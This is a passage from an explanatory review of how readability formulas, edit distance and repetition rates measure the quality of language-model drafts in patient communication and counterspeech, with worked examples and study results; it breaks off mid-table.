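A formula can also guide the writing. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, wanted answers to questions about eye disease to be about as hard to read as the questions. They collected 400 questions from YouTube comments and had four models answer each one under four sets of instructions, for a total of 6,400 answers. When the models had to judge a question's difficulty from its wording, the reading levels of the answers and questions matched little better than by chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.10 to 0.21. When a short program first calculated the question's Flesch score and the instructions gave the model a target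 level, kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.94.

Part of that gain is circular, because the same formula was used to set the target and to score the result. Under three other formulas, the best model's 0.94 fell to between 0.58 and 0.73. That was still far above the 0.10 to 0.17 it reached when it judged the questions by their wording, but not much better than the 0.52 to 0.64 it reached when the instructions gave it the Flesch formula and it had to do the calculation itself. The models varied greatly at this calculation. GPT 5.2's estimates of the Flesch score barely correlated with the real scores (0.09), while Gemini 3's correlated strongly (0.90).

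Whether meeting a readability target helps patients is less settled. İlgen and Hattab cite a controlled study in which simpler health texts raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 59%. In the osteonecrosis study, Cao and colleagues cite a randomised trial suggesting that easier text alone does not reliably improve what patients learn.

### Does easier reading go with accuracy?

If readable drafts were also more often accurate, a hospital could use a readability formula to decide which drafts to check most closely. An early study gave little reason to expect this. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, asked 16 primary care physicians in New York to rate replies to real patient messages without knowing whether GPT-4 or a clinician had written them. The physicians rated the information in both sets of replies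 about equally and preferred the model's communication style. They considered 69% of the model's drafts usable, meaning better than starting from a blank page, against 65% of the clinicians' replies. Yet the model's drafts were harder to read, with a reading grade level of 8.1 against 6.5.

The review by Hu and colleagues describes the usable drafts in this study as the more complex ones. The published figures support a weaker claim, because they compare all the model's drafts with all the clinicians' replies and do not show whether the usable drafts were harder to read than the unusable ones. The physicians also agreed with each other very little, so the study is best read as a sign that readability scores and doctors' approval do not always match. Hu and colleagues summarise another early study, of ten questions from patients having breast reconstruction, in which the chatbots' replies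 were less readable than the clinicians' but not significantly different in accuracy.

Studies of recent models have measured readability and accuracy in the same answers. In the osteonecrosis study, each of the six models answered 36 questions in both English and Chinese, for a total of 432 answers. Two orthopaedic specialists scored every answer for accuracy against points they had drawn from clinical guidelines, and their scores agreed closely (weighted kappa 0.84). Readability did not correlate significantly with accuracy or safety in either language.

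In English, answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 Sol had a median readability grade of 11.9, and those from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro had a median of 19.1. These grades correspond to finishing school and to years of postgraduate study. But both models had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5, and the specialists found one minor safety omission in each model's 36 answers.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers contained very little inaccuracy. Every model had a median accuracy of 5 in both languages. In the 432 answers, the specialists found 24 minor safety omissions, 8 answers with claims that the guidelines contradicted or did not support, and nothing more dangerous. Readability scores might still be related to accuracy among worse drafts.

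Bulla and colleagues had more errors to analyse because one of their four models was weaker. An ophthalmologist wrote a reference answer to each question, and model judges marked an answer as inaccurate if it contradicted the reference or contained a clinical error. On a sample of 640 answers, the judges agreed with the ophthalmologist (kappa 0.79) and with a junior doctor (0.75) slightly more than the two doctors agreed with each other (0.66).

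GPT 5.2 gave 4 inaccurate answers out of 1,600 and Gemini 3 gave 22, and readability had no relation to accuracy for either model. GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gave 218 inaccurate answers, and its easier answers were more often wrong under two of the four sets of instructions. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.5 under the instructions that used the calculator. So wherever the study found a link, easier answers were less accurate, which is the opposite of what a hospital would need.

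Simple wording may not have caused those errors. Those instructions tied the difficulty of the answer to that of the question, and GPT-OSS-20b also did worse on easy-to-read questions when it had no instruction about readability. Perhaps something about those questions made them harder to answer correctly. That explanation fits Claude less well, since its accuracy did not depend on how readable the question was.

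Martini and colleagues asked ten German specialists in the care of older people to rate 50 answers from ChatGPT 5.1 on conditions such as dementia and osteoporosis. The median rating was 4.32 out of 5 for accuracy and 1.59 for potential harm, and the median Flesch–Kincaid grade was 8.3. They give no correlation between readability and accuracy, though the study's design might have allowed one. Such a correlation would be hard to interpret, because the specialists rated how accurate the answers seemed without checking them against guidelines, and psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe statements that are easy to process. If easier answers did get higher ratings, part of the reason might be that they were more persuasive.

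A comparison of whole systems is possible with Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*. Two radiology fellows judged summaries of 100 reports by five models, all released by 2024. The models' readability scores and the share of summaries the fellows called accurate, averaged over the two of them, were as follows:

| Model | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Dale–Chall score | Judged accurate |
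|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.6 | 10.1 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.1 | 10.8 | 93.5% |
| GPT-4 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.8 | 10.6 | 96% |

Llama 3.1 had the best Dale–Chall score and the second-best Flesch–Kincaid grade, but it was clearly the least accurate. Flesch–Kincaid puts only three of the ten pairs of models in the same order as the fellows did (tau = −0.4), and Dale–Chall puts five in the same order (tau = 0). Five models are too few to establish a negative relation. When the fellows instead rated their agreement that a summary contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, Llama 3.1 still came last, but the order of the other four models changed.

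Making a text more readable can also remove information the patient needs. In the ophthalmology study, the calculator's instructions slightly lowered completeness for all four models. For GPT 5.2, the average fell from 2.91 to 2.80 on a scale from 1 to 3. The drop was much larger in an older study, *Evaluation of Prompts to Simplify Cardiovascular Disease Information* (2024), which tested a language model on 25 questions about heart disease. Without special instructions, 20 of the answers were complete. When the researchers asked for plain language, only 8 were, and adding an example did not help. A third prompt, which included a rubric, produced complete answers to all 25 questions. All three prompts improved every readability score, so a clinic that looked only at the scores could not have known that two of them left out information.

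## Edit distance and what professionals change in a draft

Readability formulas are calculated from the draft alone. Edit distance also depends on how a professional changed the draft, so it seems to add expert judgement to an automatic score without extra work. How much expert judgement it reflects depends on why people edit.

### How to count the changes

The usual count is the Levenshtein distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein published in the 1960s. Suppose a draft contains the phrase "scan in six months" and the clinician changes it to "next scan in three months". A program finds the distance by filling in a table:

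| | (nothing) | next | scan | in | three | months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| scan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| in | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| six | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each number is the fewest edits that turn the draft's words down to that row into the corrected words up to that column. The top row and left column are easy, since making "next scan" out of nothing takes two insertions. For every other cell the program compares three numbers:

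- the number above plus 1, for deleting a draft word
- the number to the left plus 1, for inserting a corrected word
- the number diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two words differ and plus 0 if they match

The algorithm keeps the smallest value. The diagonal neighbour of the cell for "six" and "three" is 1, because turning "scan in" into "next scan in" takes one insertion. Replacing "six" with "three" adds another edit, so the cell's value is 2. The last words match, so the bottom right cell, which gives the edit distance, is also 2.

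Two edits matter more in a phrase than in a 500-word note, so researchers divide the number of edits by the length of the longer text. This normalised distance always lies between 0 and 1, and here it is 2/5, or 0.4. Counting characters instead of words also gives 0.4 for this pair (10 edits in 25 characters), but the two measures often differ. In a weather forecast that Reiter uses as a teaching example, the computer's text is 8 word edits or 27 character edits away from the forecaster's. That is more than half of the words but only a third of the characters, because "decreasing" and "becoming" share letters that need no character edits.

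HTER differs from the normalised distance in two ways. It counts a moved phrase as one edit, and it divides by the length of the corrected version. If a clinician changes "After meals take one tablet" to "Take one tablet after meals", HTER is 1/5, or 0.2. Levenshtein distance does not allow moves, so the same change takes two deletions and two insertions, and the normalised distance is 4/5, or 0.8. HTER can also exceed 1. It is 2 for the doctor who cut a 300-word draft to 100 words, while the normalised distance is 0.67.

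Published percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were calculated. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, the Dutch hospital's study, calculates "words adjusted" as only the difference in length between the draft and the sent reply, divided by the draft's length. By that measure, clinicians adjusted a median of 46% of the draft's words when they ignored it and opened a blank reply, and 51% when they started from the draft but kept almost none of it.

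All these formulas give every word the same weight. Suppose a draft tells a patient, "Take 10 mg warfarin every evening with water and call us if you notice bleeding." Warfarin prevents blood clots, and too much of it can cause fatal bleeding. If the right dose is 1 mg, the clinician changes one word in 15, and HTER is 0.07. If the clinician also changes the greeting "Hi Anna, thanks for your message" to "Dear Anna, thank you for your message", that is three edits in seven words, and HTER for the greeting is 0.43. The greeting change therefore scores about six times as high as the dose correction, even though the correction prevents a tenfold overdose.

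### Edit distance and correction time

The best-known evidence for edit distance concerns the time that corrections take. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five general practitioners listen to recordings of 57 mock consultations and correct five notes for each one. The team did not tell the evaluators that models had written four of the notes and the consulting doctor had written the fifth. A program timed the corrections, and the evaluators also listed every incorrect statement and omission.

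The team then tested 18 automatic metrics against the correction times. Each metric compares the draft with a second text, and the team had three such texts to choose from. The table shows Spearman correlations, which are Pearson correlations calculated on rankings, for three of the most successful metrics. METEOR matches words, including synonyms, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of words.

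| Metric | Against the consulting doctor's note | Against the evaluator's own notes | Against the corrected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edit distance | 0.547 | 0.453 | 0.780 |
| BERTScore | 0.497 | 0.340 | 0.688 |
| METEOR | 0.415 | 0.203 | 0.667 |

Character edit distance, the oldest and simplest of the three metrics, did best in every column. Reiter, who took part in the study, sums this up in his lecture as "1960s tech beats 2020s tech". The 0.780 correlation is high partly because the corrected draft is the product of the editing that the team timed. An evaluator who wants to predict correction time before the draft is corrected has to use one of the other two columns, where the correlations are moderate at best. Counting the sentences in the draft gave a correlation of 0.413. Against the consulting doctor's note, BERTScore did modestly better than the sentence count and METEOR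 barely better. Against the evaluators' own notes, both did worse than the sentence count.

Correction time correlated at 0.829 with the total number of incorrect statements and omissions. The correlation was stronger for omissions alone (0.781) than for incorrect statements alone (0.599). Moramarco and colleagues suggest that typing in a missing statement takes longer than deleting a wrong one. If so, a measure of effort will understate incorrect statements that a doctor can quickly delete.

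These results come from an earlier generation of models. The generated notes contained an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions each, and when a draft is that poor, most edits fix errors or omissions. The doctors' own notes give a better idea of what happens with good drafts. On average, the evaluators still spent 96.5 seconds on each and found 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. The study's lead clinician checked one of these notes and found nothing wrong with it. The statements marked "incorrect" were conditions that the consulting doctor had inferred but the patient had never named.

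### Heavy editing of good notes at UC Davis

Taylor describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that collected editing figures and quality ratings for notes in real use. For two months in 2024, 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe, a program that listens to a visit and drafts the note. It drafted 7,545 notes, and the supplier could provide editing figures for 960 of them. In those 960, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) untouched.

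The doctors also rated 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They recorded whether the scribe had wrongly included, omitted or invented anything, or shown bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it might do if left uncorrected. In 19 drafts (5.3%) they found an error rated 4 or 5. Some errors could be corrected by changing a few words, for example a mistaken instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, or to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

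A draft could lose up to one point for each of the four kinds of error, so a draft with no errors scored 4. All 26 rated notes from ear, nose and throat doctors scored 4. Yet doctors in this specialty edited the most, changing a median of 34.4% of words. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 9.5% in internal medicine, where some drafts scored below 2. The amount of editing therefore did not reflect the number of errors across these specialties.

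The comparison is rough, because only three ear, nose and throat doctors took part and the supplier's figures cover 21 of their notes. The score also ignored style and layout, so these doctors may have been rewriting notes they considered accurate. More importantly, the team did not compare editing with quality for each note, so the pilot does not show whether doctors heavily edited the drafts with dangerous errors, or whether any of the 143 untouched notes contained one. Taylor says the health system is now comparing the supplier's figures with doctors' ratings.

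Personal habit may explain much of the variation. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited AI drafts. Of these, 28 seemed to restructure drafts wholesale, 4 changed almost nothing, and the rest fell in between. The mix of editing styles did not differ significantly between specialties (p = 0.083). In a specialty with only three doctors, one or two habitual rewriters would be enough to produce a figure like 34.4%.

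### Hospital courses and blinded ratings

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) came closer to linking editing and quality. A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. For each of 100 patients in New York, the team compared the course a doctor had written with one written by a tool using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten trainee doctors edited both versions without knowing who had written which. They had 10 minutes to read the patient's record and 3 minutes to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented content.

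The trainees changed an average of 31.5% of each model-written text and 44.8% of each doctor-written text, measured as normalised character distance. Part of the gap comes from the normalisation, because the model's texts were longer (282 words against 226). The raw number of character edits did not differ significantly (617 for the model's texts and 782 for the doctors'). The trainees removed similar amounts from both but added far more to the doctors' texts.

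Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions, again without knowing their origin, with two judging each pair. On a scale from −10 to 10, where positive numbers favour the text that began as the model's, completeness averaged 3.00 and freedom from invented content averaged −0.98. Conciseness, cohesion and the combined score showed no significant difference. The senior doctors found less invented content in the version that began as a doctor's text in 52 of the 200 comparisons, and less in the version that began as the model's in 19. Most of these differences were slight.

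Trainees edited the model's texts less, and Small and colleagues conclude from this that those texts were of higher quality. The ratings support that conclusion for completeness but suggest the opposite for accuracy, since these texts had slightly more false content after editing. Trainees also had only three minutes per text, so the edit distance measures what they noticed and had time to change, which may be less than what needed changing.

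The team also used numerical representations of meaning to estimate how much editing had changed what the texts said. By this measure, the meaning of the model's texts changed by only 2.4%, although the trainees had edited almost a third of the characters. Perhaps they mostly trimmed and rephrased. But Oliva and colleagues warn that such scores can miss a reversed instruction, so a small change in the score does not guarantee a small change in the advice.

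### An edit score without any editing

At Dartmouth, Seegmiller and colleagues estimated edits instead of observing them, by checking which points in a clinician's own reply also appear in a model's draft. Let M be the number of matching points, A the number the clinician would have to add and D the number the clinician would have to delete. The score is

edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose the clinician's reply makes five points, the draft makes ten, and two appear in both. Then M = 2, A = 3 and D = 8, and the score is 4/15, or 0.27. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the draft worth keeping, 2/10) and recall (the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers, 2/5).

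The highest score among the commercial models in the study was very close to this example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions that described what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 0.26 on content, with a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. It scored 0.64 on the looser comparison, of the kinds of thing a reply does. The team also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated each clinician's reply as a draft for the others. These replies scored 0.24 on content and 0.62 on the looser comparison. So two clinicians largely agree on what sort of reply a message calls for but differ on its content. A score of 0.26 alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's drafts are bad or as good as a colleague's.

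Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the best scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing, compared with deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply. In the example, that would take 10 deletions and 5 additions, and keeping the two matching points saves 4 of those 15 steps. A clinician who starts from a blank reply has only five points to write, so the figure does not mean a quarter less work than answering without a draft. The correction times in the consultation study also give reason to doubt the score's equal weighting of additions and deletions.

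The study is more informative about what the models got wrong. Without special instructions, the small models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of replies. The same models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, against 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft said that the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Edit distance would record that as the replacement of about a sentence, much like a change of style.

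Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians edited less than 30% of it. The team did not time anyone in the study but plans to do so next.

### Why professionals edit

An edit may correct an error, fill a gap, adapt the text to local practice or suit the editor's taste. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, studied nine eye doctors in India who answered patients' questions about cataract surgery. The first, second and last examples below come from the Irvine study, and the eye doctors supplied the one about local practice:

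| Likely reason | Draft | Edited version | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Keppra "one pump" | Keppra "500 mg" | 2 |
| Omission | "Cramping" | "Cramping at night" | 2 |
| Local practice | "ECCE" | "SICS" | 1 |
| Personal style | "right arm" | "R arm" | 1 |

Keppra is an epilepsy drug. ECCE and SICS are two types of cataract operation, and SICS is the more common in India. The counts are nearly the same, though a mistake about the drug could harm the patient and "right arm" will not harm anyone.

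At Irvine, most edits concerned clinical content. Orders and tests came up in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, and a passage could fall under several headings. Terminology came up in 11.6%, and tone or degree of certainty in 7.2%. These figures give edit distance some support, since most edits seem to concern things that matter, but the researchers say they cannot determine the reason for any given edit. They had no recordings of the visits and did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct. Their 11 categories also leave out reordering and shortening, which the researchers saw often. Turning a paragraph into a numbered list can produce a large distance without changing any facts.

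For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the same hospital about why they edited drafts. Seventeen mentioned errors, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Twenty-six mentioned making the style more professional or shorter, 25 mentioned adding the detail their specialty expects, and 25 mentioned meeting billing, legal or evidential standards. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "not lupus", as protection in case the diagnosis changed. These figures count clinicians rather than edits, so they do not show how much of the editing each reason explains. The interviews do show that a clinician can have a good professional reason to change a draft that contains no mistakes.

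The eye doctors' edits are easier to classify because the researchers could talk to the doctors and knew exactly what they had changed. Each doctor wrote some answers from scratch, edited some of GPT-4o's drafts directly, and corrected others by giving the model instructions. Across both kinds of editing, the researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 9 rewordings and 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, which made up about one change in five. One draft said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor corrected it to say that they do for some steps. Another told patients not to eat for six hours beforehand, which is the rule for general anaesthesia, but most cataract patients have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two hours.

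The deletions mostly removed padding, such as a closing line telling the patient to consult a doctor. Edits to fit local practice appeared in all four groups. Doctors changed prices from dollars to rupees and added advice to avoid sunlight and dust. These edits show that the instructions to the model did not mention India, an easily fixed fault in the setup. Edit distance would count them in the same way as the correction of a false statement about needles.

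With direct editing, doctors changed only 34 of 144 drafts. One doctor left in advice to wait one week before washing the hair, although he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as a sign of automation bias, which an edit distance of zero does not reveal.

Whether professionals lengthen or shorten a draft also depends on the task and on their role. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note across 248 notes and deleted a median of zero, while the eye doctors mostly cut text. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that physicians in New York favoured shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so physicians might shorten a draft that support staff would lengthen.

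Professionals sometimes add information that the model never had. Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of treating such additions as corrections by training three small models on simulated edits to hospital summaries. Models trained on all the edits wrote summaries that were more like the doctors' but contained more statements that the patient's record did not support, because they had learned to add the sort of detail doctors add without a source for it. When the team first removed edits that the record could not explain and edits that reflected personal taste, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the record.

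Jeong and colleagues also propose a better unit to count. Their "atomic edit" is the smallest change that serves a single intention, so rewriting a greeting is one edit and correcting a dose is one edit, however many words each takes. A language model split the changes into atomic edits and described the intention behind each. Long edits therefore no longer count for more than short ones, but someone must still decide which intentions matter.

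### Effort and quality

Edit distance works best as a measure of effort, but it leaves out the time spent reading a draft. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept more than a tenth of a draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, against 88 for those who started with a blank reply. But they took 53 seconds to begin, against 34, presumably because they had a draft to read. Total time was 153 seconds against 157, which is not a significant difference. The eye doctors spent 50 seconds on each draft that they edited directly and 52 on each answer that they wrote from scratch. A clinician can spend a minute carefully reading a draft and change nothing, so a hospital that wants to know whether drafts save time should measure time directly.

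Bach, Babic and colleagues warn in *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* that a draft can be useful even when the final reply looks nothing like it. They studied a 2024 trial at the help desk of DNV, a company that certifies the safety of ships. Its experts answer questions such as whether a ship with a broken radar may sail. Of 51 experts who had tried the drafts, 36 said they modified them extensively. While 43 thought the language was good, 44 disagreed that the drafts were accurate, so a measure of fluency would have been badly misleading here. Yet 40 intended to go on using the drafts, and the researchers had watched experts use them to gather ideas for a reply.

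They also compared 2,306 drafts with the replies that experts sent, using a similarity score based on numerical representations of meaning. The drafts fell into two groups, one fairly close to the sent reply and one far from it. Many of the least similar drafts were generic, asking for more context or telling the customer to contact the relevant office. A crude comparison with the final text works well for finding such drafts, because experts have to change nearly the whole reply.

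Edit distance works much less well for the drafts that matter most in high-stakes communication, those that are good except for one dangerous detail. For these drafts, the distance is small if the professional catches the error and zero if not. A large distance may come from a false statement, a test result the model could not have known, or a doctor's preference for bullet points. A clinic can therefore use edit distance to measure roughly how much rewriting its drafts cause, and whether that amount is changing for the same people doing the same work. To learn whether the drafts are accurate or appropriate, someone has to read the edits and a sample of the unedited drafts.

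## Repetition scores and a study that used every measure together

The repetition rate measures sameness across a collection of texts, which can't be seen in any single draft. If every reply from a clinic opens with the same sentence about the importance of listening to your body, each may pass a careful check, but a patient who receives five of them will notice. In 2026 an Italian team used the repetition rate alongside HTER, readability formulas, professionals' corrections and readers' ratings, all on the same replies to hateful false claims.

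### How the repetition rate works

The repetition rate comes from machine translation. A translation system can learn from a translator's corrections during a job, but this helps only if the same wording comes up again later. Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico (2014), in *The Repetition Rate of Text as a Predictor*, found that their rate predicted this benefit better than any other single feature they tried. They do not use "repetitiveness" in a negative sense.

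For each sequence length n from one to four words, a program lists the different sequences in a text and finds the share that occur more than once, rₙ. The rate is the geometric mean of the four shares:

repetition rate = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄)^(1/4)

Suppose a collection consists of two replies, "It is important to recognise that migrants pay taxes" and "It is important to recognise that women earn less". Counting sequences within each reply gives:

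| Sequence length | Different sequences | Occurring more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 2 words | 11 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 3 words | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 4 words | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

The geometric mean is 0.42. Either reply alone would score 0, because no word occurs twice in it. Most short messages would also score at or near 0, so the rate is only useful for a collection of messages.

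A text repeats more words as it gets longer, so to make collections of different sizes comparable, the program counts within a window of 1,000 words, moves the window along the text and pools the counts. Separate replies have no natural order, so researchers usually shuffle them several times and average the results. They also tend to multiply the rate by 100, so that 0.05 becomes 5.

The rate doesn't measure truth, and it doesn't show which phrases recur or whether they should. Within a window, a phrase that occurs twice also counts the same as one that occurs 20 times.

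### Stock phrases and useful repetition

Messages sometimes should repeat the same wording. A clinic may want every message about a new medicine to tell the patient, in the same words, to call an ambulance if their face or tongue swells. Rephrasing this checked wording each time would lower the repetition rate but add chances for error. Names of drugs and procedures also need to stay the same. *APEX-VW* (2026), a collection of healthcare documents for studying translation, has a repetition rate of 0.19, or 19 on the multiplied scale, and its developers consider this an advantage for research on consistent terminology.

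*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly connected to what the situation requires. For example, reassurance that may suit a patient who has just disclosed something painful is a tic when it follows a question about parking. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model's text with human writing that has a similar purpose and audience. The problem persists in new models. According to their review, the Chinese company Xiaomi released a model on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later with a version that repeated itself less.

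*Antislop* (2025) uses a human baseline of this kind to list the words and phrases that 67 models overuse most. "Flickered" was among the top 120 words for 98.5% of the models. Most of the listed expressions belong to fiction, so a clinic would need its own list. *Is Safer Better?* (2024) found that models replying to hate speech often used stock phrases such as "let's embrace" and "it is important to". Models running with safety guardrails produced 58.6% of these phrases, so guardrails cannot explain a large minority of them.

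For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 specialists in writing, language and related fields what makes machine text poor. Seven mentioned repetition, as many as mentioned factual errors. But automatic scores predicted professional copy-editors' overall verdicts poorly. The best set of features, which described sentence structure, scored at most 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sets based on vocabulary or on standard text metrics, including repetition and readability, did worse.

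Low repetition can even accompany bad replies. In *Contextualized Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2024) had 36 versions of a Llama 2 model answer toxic Reddit comments with counterspeech, which means replies that challenge hateful or false posts instead of removing them. The team combined seven automatic scores into one ranking, including readability and a diversity score that rises as replies share fewer words. About 4,800 online raters then judged seven of the versions. Half the raters also saw the conversation around each comment, and the two halves ordered 17 of the 21 pairs of versions the same way. The automatic ranking agreed with the raters who saw the conversation on only 6 of the 21 pairs, and with the other raters on 10.

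The team's follow-up, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), helps to explain why. One version that scored well on both diversity and readability wrote replies about a third as long as the basic model's. In 90.6% of them nothing marked the reply as an attempt to moderate the conversation, and 8.6% were toxic themselves. The replies were varied and easy to read, and they did not do the job. (The team had picked versions from the top and bottom of the automatic ranking, so seven typical versions might have shown a weaker conflict.)

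### A study of 324 replies to hateful false claims

Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, wrote 108 fictional posts. Each combined a false or misleading claim from a published fact-check with a stereotype about one of six groups, among them migrants, Muslims and disabled people. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered each post in three styles, for a total of 324 replies of two sentences each:

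- In the fact-checker style, the model received a fact-checking article and had to be precise, impartial and unemotional.
- In the campaigner style, it received material that non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had published against the stereotype. It had to be kind, support the targeted group and acknowledge fears behind the post.
- In the mixed style, it received both sources and a combination of the two sets of instructions.

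Eleven fact-checkers and 12 NGO workers then corrected the replies. Each group corrected the replies in its own style and some of those in the mixed style, and only one person saw each reply. They checked the facts against the source, marked the passages that supported the reply, and made the text natural and consistent with the instructions. This took 44 hours, or about eight minutes per reply. Preparing the instructions, sources and posts had taken about five person-months.

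One fictional post claims that even Barack Obama thought it unfair to let people into the country unchecked. The model replied that Obama had voiced concerns about immigration but did not consider secure borders a full solution. The reply's second sentence began "It's important to recognize" and praised immigrants' contributions to society. The fact-checker added that Obama had made the remark as a senator in 2005, tightened the wording and deleted the second sentence because it did not suit a fact-checker's neutral style. By a hand count, the correction took 37 word edits and produced a 33-word reply, an HTER of about 1.1. Deleting the second sentence took 24 of the edits, and adding the missing context took only five.

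The table gives the results by style and by the profession of the people who made the corrections. The HTER averages include unedited replies as zeros, and a higher Reading Ease score means an easier text.

| Style | Corrected by | Replies | Share edited | HTER | Repetition rate before and after | Reading Ease before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45.4% | 0.215 | 3.0 → 2.6 | 24.6 → 29.4 |
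| Campaigner | NGO workers | 108 | 73.1% | 0.264 | 7.3 → 5.5 | 18.0 → 21.8 |
| Mixed | Fact-checkers | 32 | 43.8% | 0.128 | 4.8 → 4.9 | 15.2 → 21.7 |
| Mixed | NGO workers | 76 | 68.4% | 0.241 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 13.5 → 22.6 |

### Before and after editing

Editing lowered the repetition rate in three of the four groups. The rate rose slightly in the smallest group, whose 32 short replies fill at most about three of the 1,000-word windows.

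In the fact-checker style, editors most often removed "claim" and "false", probably because the model kept writing that "the claim" about something "is false". In the campaigner style, they most often removed "important" and "recognize". Martone and colleagues think the model was imitating a stereotype of each profession. "It's important to recognize" was also common in the mixed style, where NGO workers tended to cut it and fact-checkers more often left it in. The fact-checkers had seen the phrase less often in their own style, so they may have been less tired of it.

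The campaigner drafts had the highest repetition rate partly because several replies drew on the same NGO material, not only because of the model's habits. A hospital that drafts many messages from one leaflet would see the same effect.

Readability improved in every group, mainly because editors split long sentences. The edited replies were still hard to read, with Flesch–Kincaid grades of about 16 to 18, the level of a university graduate, although they were meant for people scrolling through social media.

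Human raters also favoured the edited versions. Six volunteers with experience of judging machine-written text compared 78 drafts with their corrected versions without being told which was which. They judged 21 of the pairs twice, making 99 comparisons:

| Question | Preferred the draft | Preferred the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Which follows the instructions more closely? | 31 | 68 |
| Which is more precise and complete? | 35 | 64 |
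| Which is more natural and easier to understand? | 36 | 63 |

So by every measure, professional editing improved the drafts. *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation* (2023) also found that expert editing made replies much less repetitive, though it took more edits.

But drafts that people edit may still be more repetitive than text they write themselves. Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026), in *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, had 23 experts produce whole dialogues against hateful misinformation in different ways. Dialogues written by hand had a repetition rate of 2.5, compared with 4.3 for those made by editing a complete model-written dialogue and 7.9 for those built turn by turn from a different model's suggestions. Editing a complete draft was much faster, though, taking 96 seconds per turn against 236 for writing by hand. Bonaldi and colleagues conclude that drafts push experts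 towards particular words.

Editing can also raise the repetition rate. When experts corrected machine translations of the dialogues, the rate rose from 3.1 to 4.2 in Spanish and from 2.7 to 3.5 in Italian. Bonaldi and colleagues attribute this to light editing that left repetitive phrases in place, but the average HTER was above 1 in both languages, so the editing was not light. The experts may instead have made the terminology more consistent, which would be an improvement.

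### Comparing the three styles

The measures stop agreeing when the question is which style is best. For this comparison, 37 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays participants for research, rated the edited replies. They answered as bystanders reading the exchange, on a five-point scale from "no attempt made" to "very good". The table gives the average ratings:

| Style | Challenges the false claim | Challenges the stereotype | Discourages others from agreeing | Promotes empathy |
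|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 1.96 |
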